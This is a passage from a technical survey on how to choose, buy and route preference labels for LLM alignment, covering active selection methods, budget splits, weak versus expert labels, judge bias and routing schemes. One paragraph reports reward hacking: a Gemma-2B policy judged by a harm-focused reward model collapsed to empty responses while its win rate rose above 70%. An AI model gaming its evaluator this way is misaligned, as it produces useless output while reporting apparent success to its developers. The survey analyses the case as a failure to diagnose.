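Their most useful finding for a developer may come from a side experiment, in which they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of example answers and then trained both versions on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. Labels chosen to suit one policy may therefore work poorly for a team that wants to reuse them on several.

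### One round of Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses among options of uncertain value by drawing one plausible guess about the values at random and picking the best option under that guess. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a double version, which draws two guesses and picks the best option under each, giving a pair to compare. They drew the guesses from the members of a reward model ensemble.

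Suppose the ensemble has three members and the policy has written four answers to the question of why the sky is blue:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wavelengths | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| "It just is." | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Off topic | −3 | 0 | −1 |

The system draws member 3, which scores bouncing balls highest, so that becomes the first response. It then draws member 1, which also scores bouncing balls highest, so it draws again. Member 2 scores wavelengths highest, and that becomes the second response.

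The annotator prefers bouncing balls. Before the label, the three members gave this outcome probabilities of 73%, 27% and 62%. All three now train on the label, with each update scaled by one minus the member's probability, so member 2 changes most. After a few more labels like this one, member 2 will probably rank bouncing balls first too. Once it does, the draws keep returning the same response. Dwaracherla and colleagues stop drawing after 30 attempts and pick the second response at random.

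A rule that picks the pair with the highest variance would instead have chosen "It just is." against the off-topic answer. The members' probabilities that "It just is." wins are 95%, 5% and 50%, which gives a variance of 0.137, compared with 0.039 for bouncing balls against wavelengths. But every member scores "It just is." and the off-topic answer far below the other two, so the label would improve the reward model without changing which answer a good policy gives.

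### What Thompson sampling achieved

Dwaracherla and colleagues chose each pair from 100 candidate responses written by Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and labelled 32 pairs at a time with a simulated annotator. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind. Choosing high-scoring responses with a single reward model, which has no measure of uncertainty, also did much worse.

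They traced one prompt to see why. The simulated annotator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the single reward model scored the wrong response higher, because nothing had triggered a recheck of that ranking. The ensemble also ranked the two wrongly at times, but its members still disagreed, and it eventually corrected the ranking.

The policy never changed in this experiment. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each test prompt, and the reward model picked one. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEA, a system that combines Thompson sampling with a policy trained as labels arrive.

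Liu and colleagues choose the selection method according to who compares the responses. A company that asks users of a live chatbot to compare responses wants both to be good, so double Thompson sampling is suitable. For paid annotators, who can read a bad response without harm, SEA picks the first response by Thompson sampling. The second is the response whose predicted comparison with the first varies most across the ensemble. In the example, if bouncing balls comes first, the second is again wavelengths.

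"Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs" tested its method, SEA, on Reddit summaries with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and up to 50,000 labels. The current policy wrote 20 responses to each post, and an ensemble of 20 small networks chose two of them to compare. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO with random pairs to reach the same win rates. After the first 1,000 labels, about 30% of SEA's training pairs carried synthetic labels from the ensemble, so selection doesn't account for the whole saving. But a version that used the ensemble only to choose pairs also beat random selection.

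SEA's mixed rule gave the best final policies, pure variance came second and double Thompson sampling came last. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found double Thompson sampling better than variance. The results probably differ because DPO trains directly on the chosen pair, and Liu and colleagues point out that it learns little from two similarly good responses. Updating the policy may also make the variance rule waste fewer labels, because fewer candidates are hopeless. This would help explain why Asghari and colleagues' online system did well with variance-based choice.

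### Optimism in the training loss

A developer can also leave the pairs alone and change the loss so that the policy seeks out unfamiliar responses. This is the approach of XPO, the exploratory version of DPO by Xie and colleagues, whose argument for exploration appeared in the section on coverage. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. The loss is

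DPO loss + α · log π(ỹ | x)

Minimising the extra term makes the reference policy's typical responses less probable. To see why this counts as optimism, take the formula behind DPO, with V(x) in place of β · log Z(x):

β · log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) is the highest value of J achievable on the prompt. If the best policy makes an ordinary response very unlikely, V(x) must be far above that response's score, which means much better responses must exist. The extra term therefore favours policies that imply much better responses exist, as long as the labels don't contradict this. The policy then produces those responses, and the next round of labels tests whether they are better.

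SELM, developed independently at about the same time, adds a very similar term. Liu and colleagues consider the two so alike that they tested only XPO. XPO did slightly better than ordinary online DPO at 1 billion parameters and worse at the larger sizes. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels instead of the reward model, XPO finished ahead of online DPO. The bonus may help, but so far its effect looks small and inconsistent compared with that of choosing pairs with an ensemble.

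### Rare prompts and lopsided comparisons

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave the policy a constant amount short of optimal when the label budget is small. With their active method, the shortfall after T labels is at most on the order of 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of labels halves this bound.

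A constant loss can arise if, for example, one prompt in 10,000 asks about medicine doses, and only comparisons on such prompts reveal that annotators want exact figures there. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing them all, and in that case the policy's answers about doses don't improve. A rule that selects prompts unlike those already labelled would pick a dose prompt early. The result matters most to a developer who cares about the worst case, because a mistake on one prompt in 10,000 barely lowers J when J is an average over all prompts.

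Guarantees like this one don't always hold when a method is adapted to a real language model. Mehta, Das and colleagues (2023) propose a rule for DPO based on confidence intervals for the implicit reward in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, and acknowledge that it lacks the guarantee of their original rule. Kveton and colleagues note that many papers in this field present one algorithm for the proof and another for practical use.

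Other theoretical work concerns the range of the scores. The number of labels required for XPO's guarantee grows exponentially with this range, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Suppose the reference policy's typical response scores 0, and two much better responses score 8 and 9. Both beat the typical response more than 99.9% of the time, so finding out which is better by comparing each with the typical response would take many thousands of labels. If the two are compared directly, the one that scores 9 wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels would probably be enough.

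The number of labels needed by SE-POPO, an online algorithm published in 2025, grows polynomially with the range instead of exponentially. SE-POPO attaches the exploration bonus to the chance of winning a comparison instead of to the score, and it replaces the opponent with a stronger policy as training goes on. A developer can update the opponent this way without adopting the rest of the algorithm. Once the policy wins nearly every comparison with the reference policy, further labels on such pairs are mostly wasted, so both responses should come from recent policies.

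### Where random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) challenges active selection most directly. They ran online DPO with random pairs and with a version of Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which first picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest margins. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), the stronger Skywork, the safety-focused Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5. They measured each policy's win rate against its starting point and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

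Their results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the clearest wins for each method.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
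| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Active selection was also about 20 times slower than random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds on an H200 GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

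The benchmark losses reveal a problem with the win rates. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response can't do harm, so a judge built to detect harm may well score it higher. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

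Active selection seemed to help Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where it kept the policy's general abilities intact while random selection lost them. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection reduces variance in fragile settings. There is some support for this across all 27 combinations, as the average benchmark loss exceeded 5 points in seven with random selection and in three with active selection. But the loss of 9.6 points with Beaver has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what we would see if one run had lost 28 points and the other two nothing. One collapse in three runs against none in three is weak evidence, and in the DeBERTa row for general instructions, active selection was the one that failed.

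### Why the results conflict

The choice of uncertainty measure is the best-supported explanation. Entropy and margin describe how the policy spreads its probability, not how much it would improve with more labels. Other experiments comparing this kind of rule with alternatives also found it unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Muldrew and colleagues' rule saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion, where SEA still did well. Lin and colleagues found that the rule did worse than random selection on Llama-2, while their gradient rule did better. Oh and colleagues tested only entropy and margin, so their result is strong evidence against those measures but only weak evidence against ensembles.

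Epistemic uncertainty isn't enough by itself, however, since Melikidze and colleagues' ensemble rule did worse than random selection with DPO.

A separate reward model may explain why some systems save labels. SEA, AERO and the Google DeepMind system all have one, and all three saved labels. The reward model can choose pairs and score further responses for training, and results from SEA's version without synthetic labels suggest that both uses help. ActiveDPO is a counterexample because it beat random selection without a separate reward model, though in a smaller test. Nobody seems to have run the same selection rule with and without a reward model in otherwise identical systems, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

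Oh and colleagues point to the strength of the random baseline. They argue that modern models start out with so much knowledge that random pairs of their own responses already teach them nearly everything a label can. This is a conjecture, and the other evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues' remark about larger models supports it. But SEA beat a baseline that also used fresh random pairs, although its policies were older and weaker models. AERO is also evidence against the conjecture, because it saved labels on models about as modern as those Oh and colleagues used.

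The number of labels could matter too. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels and saw the advantage shrinking on film reviews. Oh and colleagues' reported settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, each used for four updates, and they compared only the finished policies. A rule that speeds up learning over the first thousand labels could show no benefit by the end of such a run. However, the advantage of double Thompson sampling grew with the number of labels, so this pattern isn't general.

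The size of the candidate pool may also matter. Dwaracherla and colleagues had 4,950 possible pairs for every prompt, and Lin and colleagues kept one candidate in 60. A selection rule can do little when the pool is small or full of near-duplicates. But the studies differ in so many other ways that we can only guess whether pool size affected their results.

### When selection is worth its cost

The twentyfold overhead costs little compared with human labels. If an H200 costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds per cycle cost about 14 cents, or roughly a fifth of a cent for each label in a batch of 64. At $1.30 per human label, selection pays for itself if it reduces the number of labels by 0.2%. With an LLM judge that charges one cent per label, the reduction has to be nearly a fifth, and the developer may do better to buy more labels for randomly chosen comparisons. Larger policies raise the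 overhead, and a selection rule that lowers the win rate is not worth using even if it is free.

Delay is a bigger obstacle for human annotation. SEA collected its 50,000 labels in about 390 rounds of 128, and Dwaracherla and colleagues used more than a thousand rounds. A vendor that delivers labels weekly can't support either schedule. Muldrew and colleagues used only six rounds, which would fit the contract that Lambert describes, but their selection rule has had the worst record since. The strongest results therefore come from schedules that only an LLM judge or a standing team of annotators could keep up with.

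For a developer with a few thousand human labels and five or six deliveries, a cautious plan is to use the first delivery for random pairs of clearly different responses, because there are no labels yet to base a selection rule on. The developer can then train an ensemble on those labels and use it to choose later pairs by SEA's mixed rule, from 20 or more responses per prompt. Nobody has tested this plan with so few rounds, so the tenfold and fivefold savings don't indicate what it would achieve. A developer who trains with DPO alone and has no reward model has less reason to depart from random selection, except perhaps in the second round, where the margin rule did best.

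Active selection is also a poor remedy for a policy that is losing its general abilities. The worst collapses in Oh and colleagues' experiments came with reward models as judges. None of the six combinations with a GPT-5 judge lost more than a tenth of a point on the benchmarks under either method. Developers who see responses getting shorter while the win rate climbs should replace the judge before changing how they choose pairs.

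## Splitting the budget across demonstrations, expert labels and cheap labels

The selection rules described so far assume that every gold label costs the same. A developer with a dollar budget can also choose which kinds of data to buy. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, $10,000 buys about 7,700 human comparisons or at least 500,000 synthetic ones. The developer could instead spend some of the money on paying people to write example answers.

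### Demonstrations or comparisons

A demonstration is an example answer to a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations by raising the probability of each token in them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained base models, which have only learned to predict text, on the demonstrations and then ran DPO on stored comparisons. They varied the model, the division and the budget (100 to 20,000 examples) over more than 1,000 training runs. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade school mathematics.

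Below about 1,000 examples, collecting only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, the best share of comparisons rose, often to about three quarters. The split mattered a lot. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75%.

Spending nothing on demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. Base models often answered with a bare number or phrase, even when instructed to reason in steps. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, the model reasoned in steps somewhat more often, but it didn't learn the required format and its accuracy barely improved. Spending a tenth of the budget or less on demonstrations fixed this and improved mathematics results by 15% to 20%.

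Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which almost never writes worked solutions. Consistent with this, lowering β, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly. Another possible reason is that DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair. If both show their steps, the label identifies the better solution but doesn't train the model to show steps, whereas a demonstration does so directly.

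The best split also depends on prices. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics examples for $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. For human work, the researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. The demonstration estimate seems low for a long answer, since the annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took five times as long to explain a choice as to make it. When the researchers simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, demonstrations were worth buying only with small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

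Most of the policies discussed in earlier sections had already learned to imitate example answers, so their developers have less need for demonstrations. New demonstrations are still useful for behaviour that the policy almost never produces, which comparisons of its own responses can't teach. The experiments also used DPO on stored pairs. Fresh responses and a reward model make each comparison more valuable, so using them would probably shift the best split further towards comparisons.

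### How exact the division has to be

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) looked for all the ways of dividing the budget that work nearly as well as the best one. The experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters, the same four kinds of task, and up to 15,000 training examples. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of divisions scored within 10% of the best. This near-optimal range was generally wider for larger models, and ranges found on small models mostly held for large ones.

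They recommend a three-step procedure:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget spent on demonstrations.
2. Choose a tolerance of 5% to 10%.
3. Use the midpoint of the acceptable range for the large model.

Suppose the small model scores 40%, 47%, 50%, 49% and 44% on the five divisions. With a tolerance of 10%, a score is acceptable if it is within 10% of the best score, which here means at least 45%. The acceptable divisions spend between 25% and 75% of the budget on demonstrations, so the developer spends half. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the division chosen with the small model scored within 5% of the best on the larger model 94.3% of the time, and within 10% of the best 97.1% of the time.

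A serious drawback of the procedure is that testing both extremes at the full budget of B examples requires B demonstrations and B comparisons, which is twice the developer's budget. Wang and colleagues don't count the examples used in this search toward their budget. A developer could instead run the search on public or synthetic data, if the task is similar enough.

A division of the budget can also score within 10% of the best and still waste many labels. If quadrupling the budget raises the best division's accuracy from 56% to 60%, a division that scores 56% at the larger budget is within 7% of the best but wastes three quarters of the money. This is how the division can seem unimportant here, while Raghavendra and colleagues find that it can make a fourfold difference in the budget needed.

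When demonstrations cost 2, 5 or 10 times as much as comparisons, the acceptable range generally widened. The ranges are shares of money, not of examples, so at a cost ratio of 10:1, an even split buys ten comparisons for every demonstration. Results below 5,000 examples were too erratic for the analysis, so for smaller budgets the only guidance is the rougher advice to start with demonstrations.

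### A few expert labels or many cheap ones

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging an AI system's work when reliable judgement is difficult or expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), following the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, treats this mainly as a question of cost, whereas other discussions often focus on work that no person could understand. An engineer with enough time could find out whether a model's code contains a security hole, but can't check everything the model writes that carefully. The developer therefore has to decide how much to spend on each judgement. If more capable models learn from fewer labels, the best plan may be to buy far fewer labels than is usual today and have each one made much more carefully.

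Mallen and Belrose tested this trade-off on questions with yes-or-no answers. High-quality labels were the correct answers and cost $1 each in an invented currency. Weak labels came from a small language model and cost $0.10 each. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and then on the high-quality ones.

| Budget | Weak labels | High-quality labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
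| $257 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

The table shows the best mixture at each budget. At $257, the best mixture was 90% weak labels. Ten labels in that mixture cost 9 × $0.10 + 1 × $1 = $1.90, so the budget buys about 1,350. The money is split almost equally, with about $122 spent on weak labels and about $135 on high-quality ones.

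Weak labels are useful at first because they are right more often than not. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, another dollar is better spent on correct answers. With $65, the developer can't afford enough weak labels to reach that point, but $4,097 buys enough correct answers to make weak labels unnecessary.

The experiments give some support to the argument for fewer, better labels. On multiple-choice exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 high-quality labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but didn't reliably bring out the 8B model's. Ten examples were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92%.

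Preference training may behave differently. These models probably knew many of the answers already, and the labels mainly taught them to report what they knew, whereas a model can't already know that a particular company wants short answers without jokes. The weak labeller had also learned from 8,000 correct answers that don't count towards any of the budgets. The dollar thresholds therefore don't carry over to preference labels, but it may still make sense to buy cheap labels until they stop helping and then buy expert ones.

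### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a cheap source randomly reverses the gold source's label with the same probability e for every pair of responses. When two responses are similar in quality, its label carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a gold label. If it agrees with the gold source 75% of the time, each of its labels is worth a quarter of a gold label.

At $1.30 per human label and 1.5 cents per synthetic label, synthetic labels would provide about 22 times as much information per dollar. If random mistakes were the only problem, developers should hardly ever pay for human labels.

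The same calculation helps decide whether to label one pair several times. If three independent labels are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time and is worth 0.47 of a gold label. Three such labels on different pairs are worth 0.75 of a gold label in total, about 1.6 times as much.

Much of that loss comes from throwing away the vote count. If the developer trains on all three labels, a two-to-one split counts for less than a unanimous vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three labels on one pair then provide as much information as one label on each of three pairs that differ in the same way. New pairs still have an advantage because they also average out the peculiarities of any one pair. If two explanations of the sky differ in whether they use an analogy, but one also contains a spelling mistake, asking more people to compare them won't separate the effect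 of the analogy from that of the mistake.

Repeated labels make more sense when suitable pairs are scarce, or when the training method is sensitive to wrong labels, as DPO is. They are a poor way to decide between responses that labelers prefer almost equally often. If labelers choose the better response only 57.5% of the time, as in the pair that Dwaracherla and colleagues traced, a majority vote needs about 120 labels to be right with 95% probability.

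Asking an LLM judge the same question repeatedly helps even less, because its mistakes aren't independent. Banerjee and colleagues call the judge 32 times per pair, which averages out the randomness in its sampling. But if the judge misreads a response the same way every time, all 32 verdicts will be wrong.

### Why a judge's bias does not average out

A bias pushes many labels in the same direction. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two explanations by 0.2 points, but an LLM judge adds 0.5 points to whichever is longer. The judge's labels then imply that the longer one is better by 0.3 points. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 with 100 labels and about 0.02 with 10,000, so the larger sample makes the developer very confident of the wrong answer.

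For a bias of b points and n labels, the average squared error is about

b² + 4/n

More labels shrink only the second term. In the example, b² is 0.25, so 16 unbiased labels, which would cost about $21 at $1.30 each, have the same average squared error as an unlimited number from the judge. The bias also reverses which explanation training favors. At β = 0.1, training on people's preferences would make the shorter explanation about 7 times as probable relative to the longer one, while training on the judge's would make the longer one 20 times as probable relative to the shorter.

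The cheap labels are still useful, because the judge may be unbiased on other questions, such as accuracy or the use of analogies. A developer can use the judge for those and use gold labels where a bias seems likely. For example, people could label 200 pairs that differ mainly in length. This would measure their length preference to within about 0.14 points, and comparing it with the judge's preference would reveal the bias.

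*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about estimating a statistic, such as how strongly hedging words are associated with politeness. Two AI models predict each text's politeness score for free. A developer can then pay 1 unit to learn which prediction is closer to the true score, or ρ units to learn the true score itself. The paper's method, PCAL, sets how many texts get each kind of label to make the final estimate as precise as possible.

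Some true scores are always necessary. As their share approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, provided that they contain information that the preferences lack. Whether to buy preferences as well depends on the price. In the simpler version of PCAL, which ignores the content of each text, it is worth buying some if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ measure the information in true scores, preferences and free predictions. If they are 9, 3 and 1, a true score adds 8 to the information in a free prediction and a preference adds 2. The developer should buy some preferences if a true score costs more than four times as much as a preference.

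On a dataset of 5,512 online requests, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, and they were still about as reliable as they should be. Dong and colleagues derived the preferences from existing human scores instead of collecting them directly. The theory is also about estimating a number, so a developer can't use its formula to decide how to divide a budget for training a policy.

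### Sending people the labels an LLM gets wrong

Routing sends each comparison to the label source that suits it. In the 2024 paper *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform given a particular split of comparisons between human and LLM labellers. Choosing the split with the highest predicted performance gave better reward models than using either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

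That approach needs examples labelled by both sources before it can make predictions. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds likely mistakes without such examples. An LLM labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The pairs are then sorted by the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern of the others, while a negative gap means the reward model scores the rejected response higher.

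The method keeps the LLM's labels on sorted pairs where the gap is large and positive, and automatically reverses them where the gap is most negative. People label pairs starting just above the reversed group, where the LLM is often wrong but the reward model is less confident. A new reward model is then trained on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

Xu and colleagues used 6% to 7% of the human labels to match the accuracy of full human labelling on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected data did better than policies trained on all the human labels, possibly because the human labels were noisy and the process replaced some of their random mistakes with more consistent judgements.

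The method can find a wrong label only if it conflicts with the other labels. If the LLM prefers "wavelength" to bouncing balls in 5 pairs out of 100, those 5 labels will stand out. If it prefers the longer answer nearly every time, the reward model learns to do the same, and the affected pairs look like the most reliable ones. People also check a few of the labels with large gaps, but fewer than 0.1% of the data. With 50,000 pairs, that is fewer than 50 labels, which is enough to notice a judge that is badly wrong but probably not one with a modest bias.

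### Weighting a weak judge by its confidence

A developer can also keep all the cheap labels and give the doubtful ones less influence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a language model with at most half a billion parameters on a set of human labels, then use it to label the remaining pairs. Each pair's training loss is multiplied by

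C = 2 · (σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − ½)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the small model's scores for the response it prefers and the one it rejects. If the scores are equal, the weight is 0 and the pair has no effect. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. This counteracts DPO's tendency to put the most weight on labels that contradict the policy.

With 20% of the human labels in the Anthropic data, the method scored 70.3%, while ordinary DPO scored 69.7% with all of them. The score is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained policy's response to that of the model before DPO. The method also beat DPO trained on the same human labels, whatever share of the data they made up, so the weak judge was extending those labels and not just filtering them. Weighting pairs by confidence worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40%.

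The figures come from single runs, so a difference of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because, before DPO, one policy learned to imitate responses preferred by people and the other learned to imitate responses preferred by the weak judge. If the score compares each policy with its own starting model, a worse starting model makes a high score easier to reach.

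The advantage over human labels tended to shrink as the policy grew. For Qwen models on the Anthropic data, it fell from about 10 points at 1.5 billion parameters to about 2 at 14 billion. Even 20% of this dataset is 34,000 labels, several times what many developers can afford. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe, which started from 500 labels, is closer to what a small budget allows.

### Deciding during training which prompts need gold labels

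The methods of Xu and Afzali and their colleagues start with a fixed set of pairs. AERO, the online method of Singhal and colleagues, decides where to send each prompt while the policy is training. In every round, the policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts, and an ensemble of 20 reward models scores them. Each reward model votes for its favourite response, and the method calculates the vote entropy of the prompt:

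VE(x) = −Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of votes for response j. If all 20 models vote for the bouncing balls explanation, the entropy is 0. If 10 vote for it and 10 for the wavelengths explanation, it is 0.69. With votes split 10, 5 and 5 between three responses, it is 1.04.

AERO sends prompts with high entropy to the gold source and labels the others itself. To set the threshold, it uses Otsu's method, which was designed to separate light from dark areas in images. The method tries every way of splitting the sorted entropies into a low group and a high group, and picks the one that maximises

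w₀ · w₁ · (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and u₀ and u₁ are their average entropies. For four prompts with entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0, splitting after the first gives 0.07, splitting in the middle gives 0.16 and splitting after the third gives 0.10. The last two prompts therefore go to the gold source.

For those prompts, AERO picks the pair with SEA's mixed rule. For the others, it picks the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as a synthetic label. It also discards pairs for which most of the reward models predict a preference probability close to 50%. Otherwise, two rewordings of the same good answer could split the models' votes and use up a gold label.

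The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on gold ones. If they also trained on their own labels, a mistaken preference for "wavelength" would produce labels that reinforced it. The ensemble would agree more and more, and the method would stop sending such prompts to the gold source. The first eight rounds use only gold labels, 1,024 in all, because the reward models start with random heads and their agreement is not yet informative.

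On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the final length-controlled win rates were as follows.

| Method | Gold labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.39% |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.36% |
| Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.47% |

AERO matched SEA with a third fewer gold labels, and beat online DPO by about 4 points with less than half as many. Each result comes from one run. On Arena-Hard, a different benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the style-corrected scores were 17.2% for AERO, 17.7% for online DPO and 17.0% for the untrained policy, so there was no clear benefit from any of this training on that benchmark.

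To test whether the saving came simply from using more synthetic labels, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the gold source but chose them at random. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every number of gold labels they compared. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helped, at least with noise-free labels.

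The automatic threshold is harder to justify. The researchers also tried sending a fixed share of prompts to the gold source, still choosing those with the highest entropy. The win rates below are against the starting policy, as judged by the reward model that supplied the gold labels.

| Share sent to the gold source | Gold labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
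| Automatic, about 46% | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Each fixed share had only one run, so the order of the win rates may be due to chance. But 10,400 gold labels did about as well as 39,800, which suggests that using the automatic threshold led to far more gold labels than the policy needed. Otsu's method doesn't account for price, so it would send the same prompts to the gold source whether a label cost one cent or $100. A developer who pays for human labels could start with a share of about 15% and raise it if the policy stops improving.

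Routing also leaves the ensemble's shared mistakes uncorrected. When the researchers checked 6,381 of the synthetic labels against the gold source, 76.4% agreed. The rest were wrong even though AERO had chosen prompts with little disagreement and the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. If many of those errors favour the same kind of answer, the policy will learn that bias, and routing by vote entropy won't send those prompts to the gold source for correction. Sending a small random sample of low-entropy prompts to the gold source would expose such errors.

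## Asking for more than a choice between two responses

Reading two long responses is much of an annotator's work, so answering a second question about them may take little extra time. The developer could ask how much better the chosen response is, or what is wrong with the other one. The annotator could also read more responses and rank them all.

### Bits per question

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, while a ranking of four responses has 24 possible orders and so carries up to about 4.6 bits.

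These are upper limits. For a fairer comparison, suppose four responses are about equally good, and the annotator ranks them by repeatedly picking the best of those that remain, following the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. The ranking provides the same information about the scores as 3.8 separate comparisons, while picking only the best of the four is equivalent to 1.5. Two separate comparisons also require reading four responses, so if reading takes almost all the time, ranking is nearly twice as efficient as judging two pairs, and picking only the best is less efficient.

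In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that sorting also takes time. They trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones. They timed people on three kinds of question, then used simulated annotators to count how many questions the classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. The total time is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

| Question | Time each | Questions needed | Total time |
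|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, slightly less than picking one word did. People read a word at a glance, so most of their time went to sorting. Ranking should compare better when the items are long responses.

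The evidence that richer comparisons improve a policy is weak. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes comparing behaviours in groups and 21 minutes comparing them in pairs. Group comparison produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good.

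### Why bits do not measure value

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two comparisons that nearly everyone would answer the same way. In one, the worse response has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, it gives dangerous medical advice. Because both answers are predictable, the labels carry almost no information, and each counts as one win even though correcting the medical advice matters far more.

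A label can also contain information that does not help improve the policy. One example is a choice between two rewordings of the same answer, which still takes one bit to record. A ranking contains more information than a single choice, but some of the extra information may be about the order of bad responses that a good policy would never give.

### Strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method can always find the best policy from choices alone. Suppose one policy gives safer medical answers and another writes better poems. Two developers could agree on the better response to every prompt and still want different policies, because one cares more about medicine. Their labels would be identical, so any method would give both the same policy.

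To measure importance, they asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected five labellers' answers on more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers estimated that this question made each item take 6% to 10% longer. A modified version of DPO then trains the policy to match the stated amount w:

loss = (β · h(y⁺) − β · h(y⁻) − w)²

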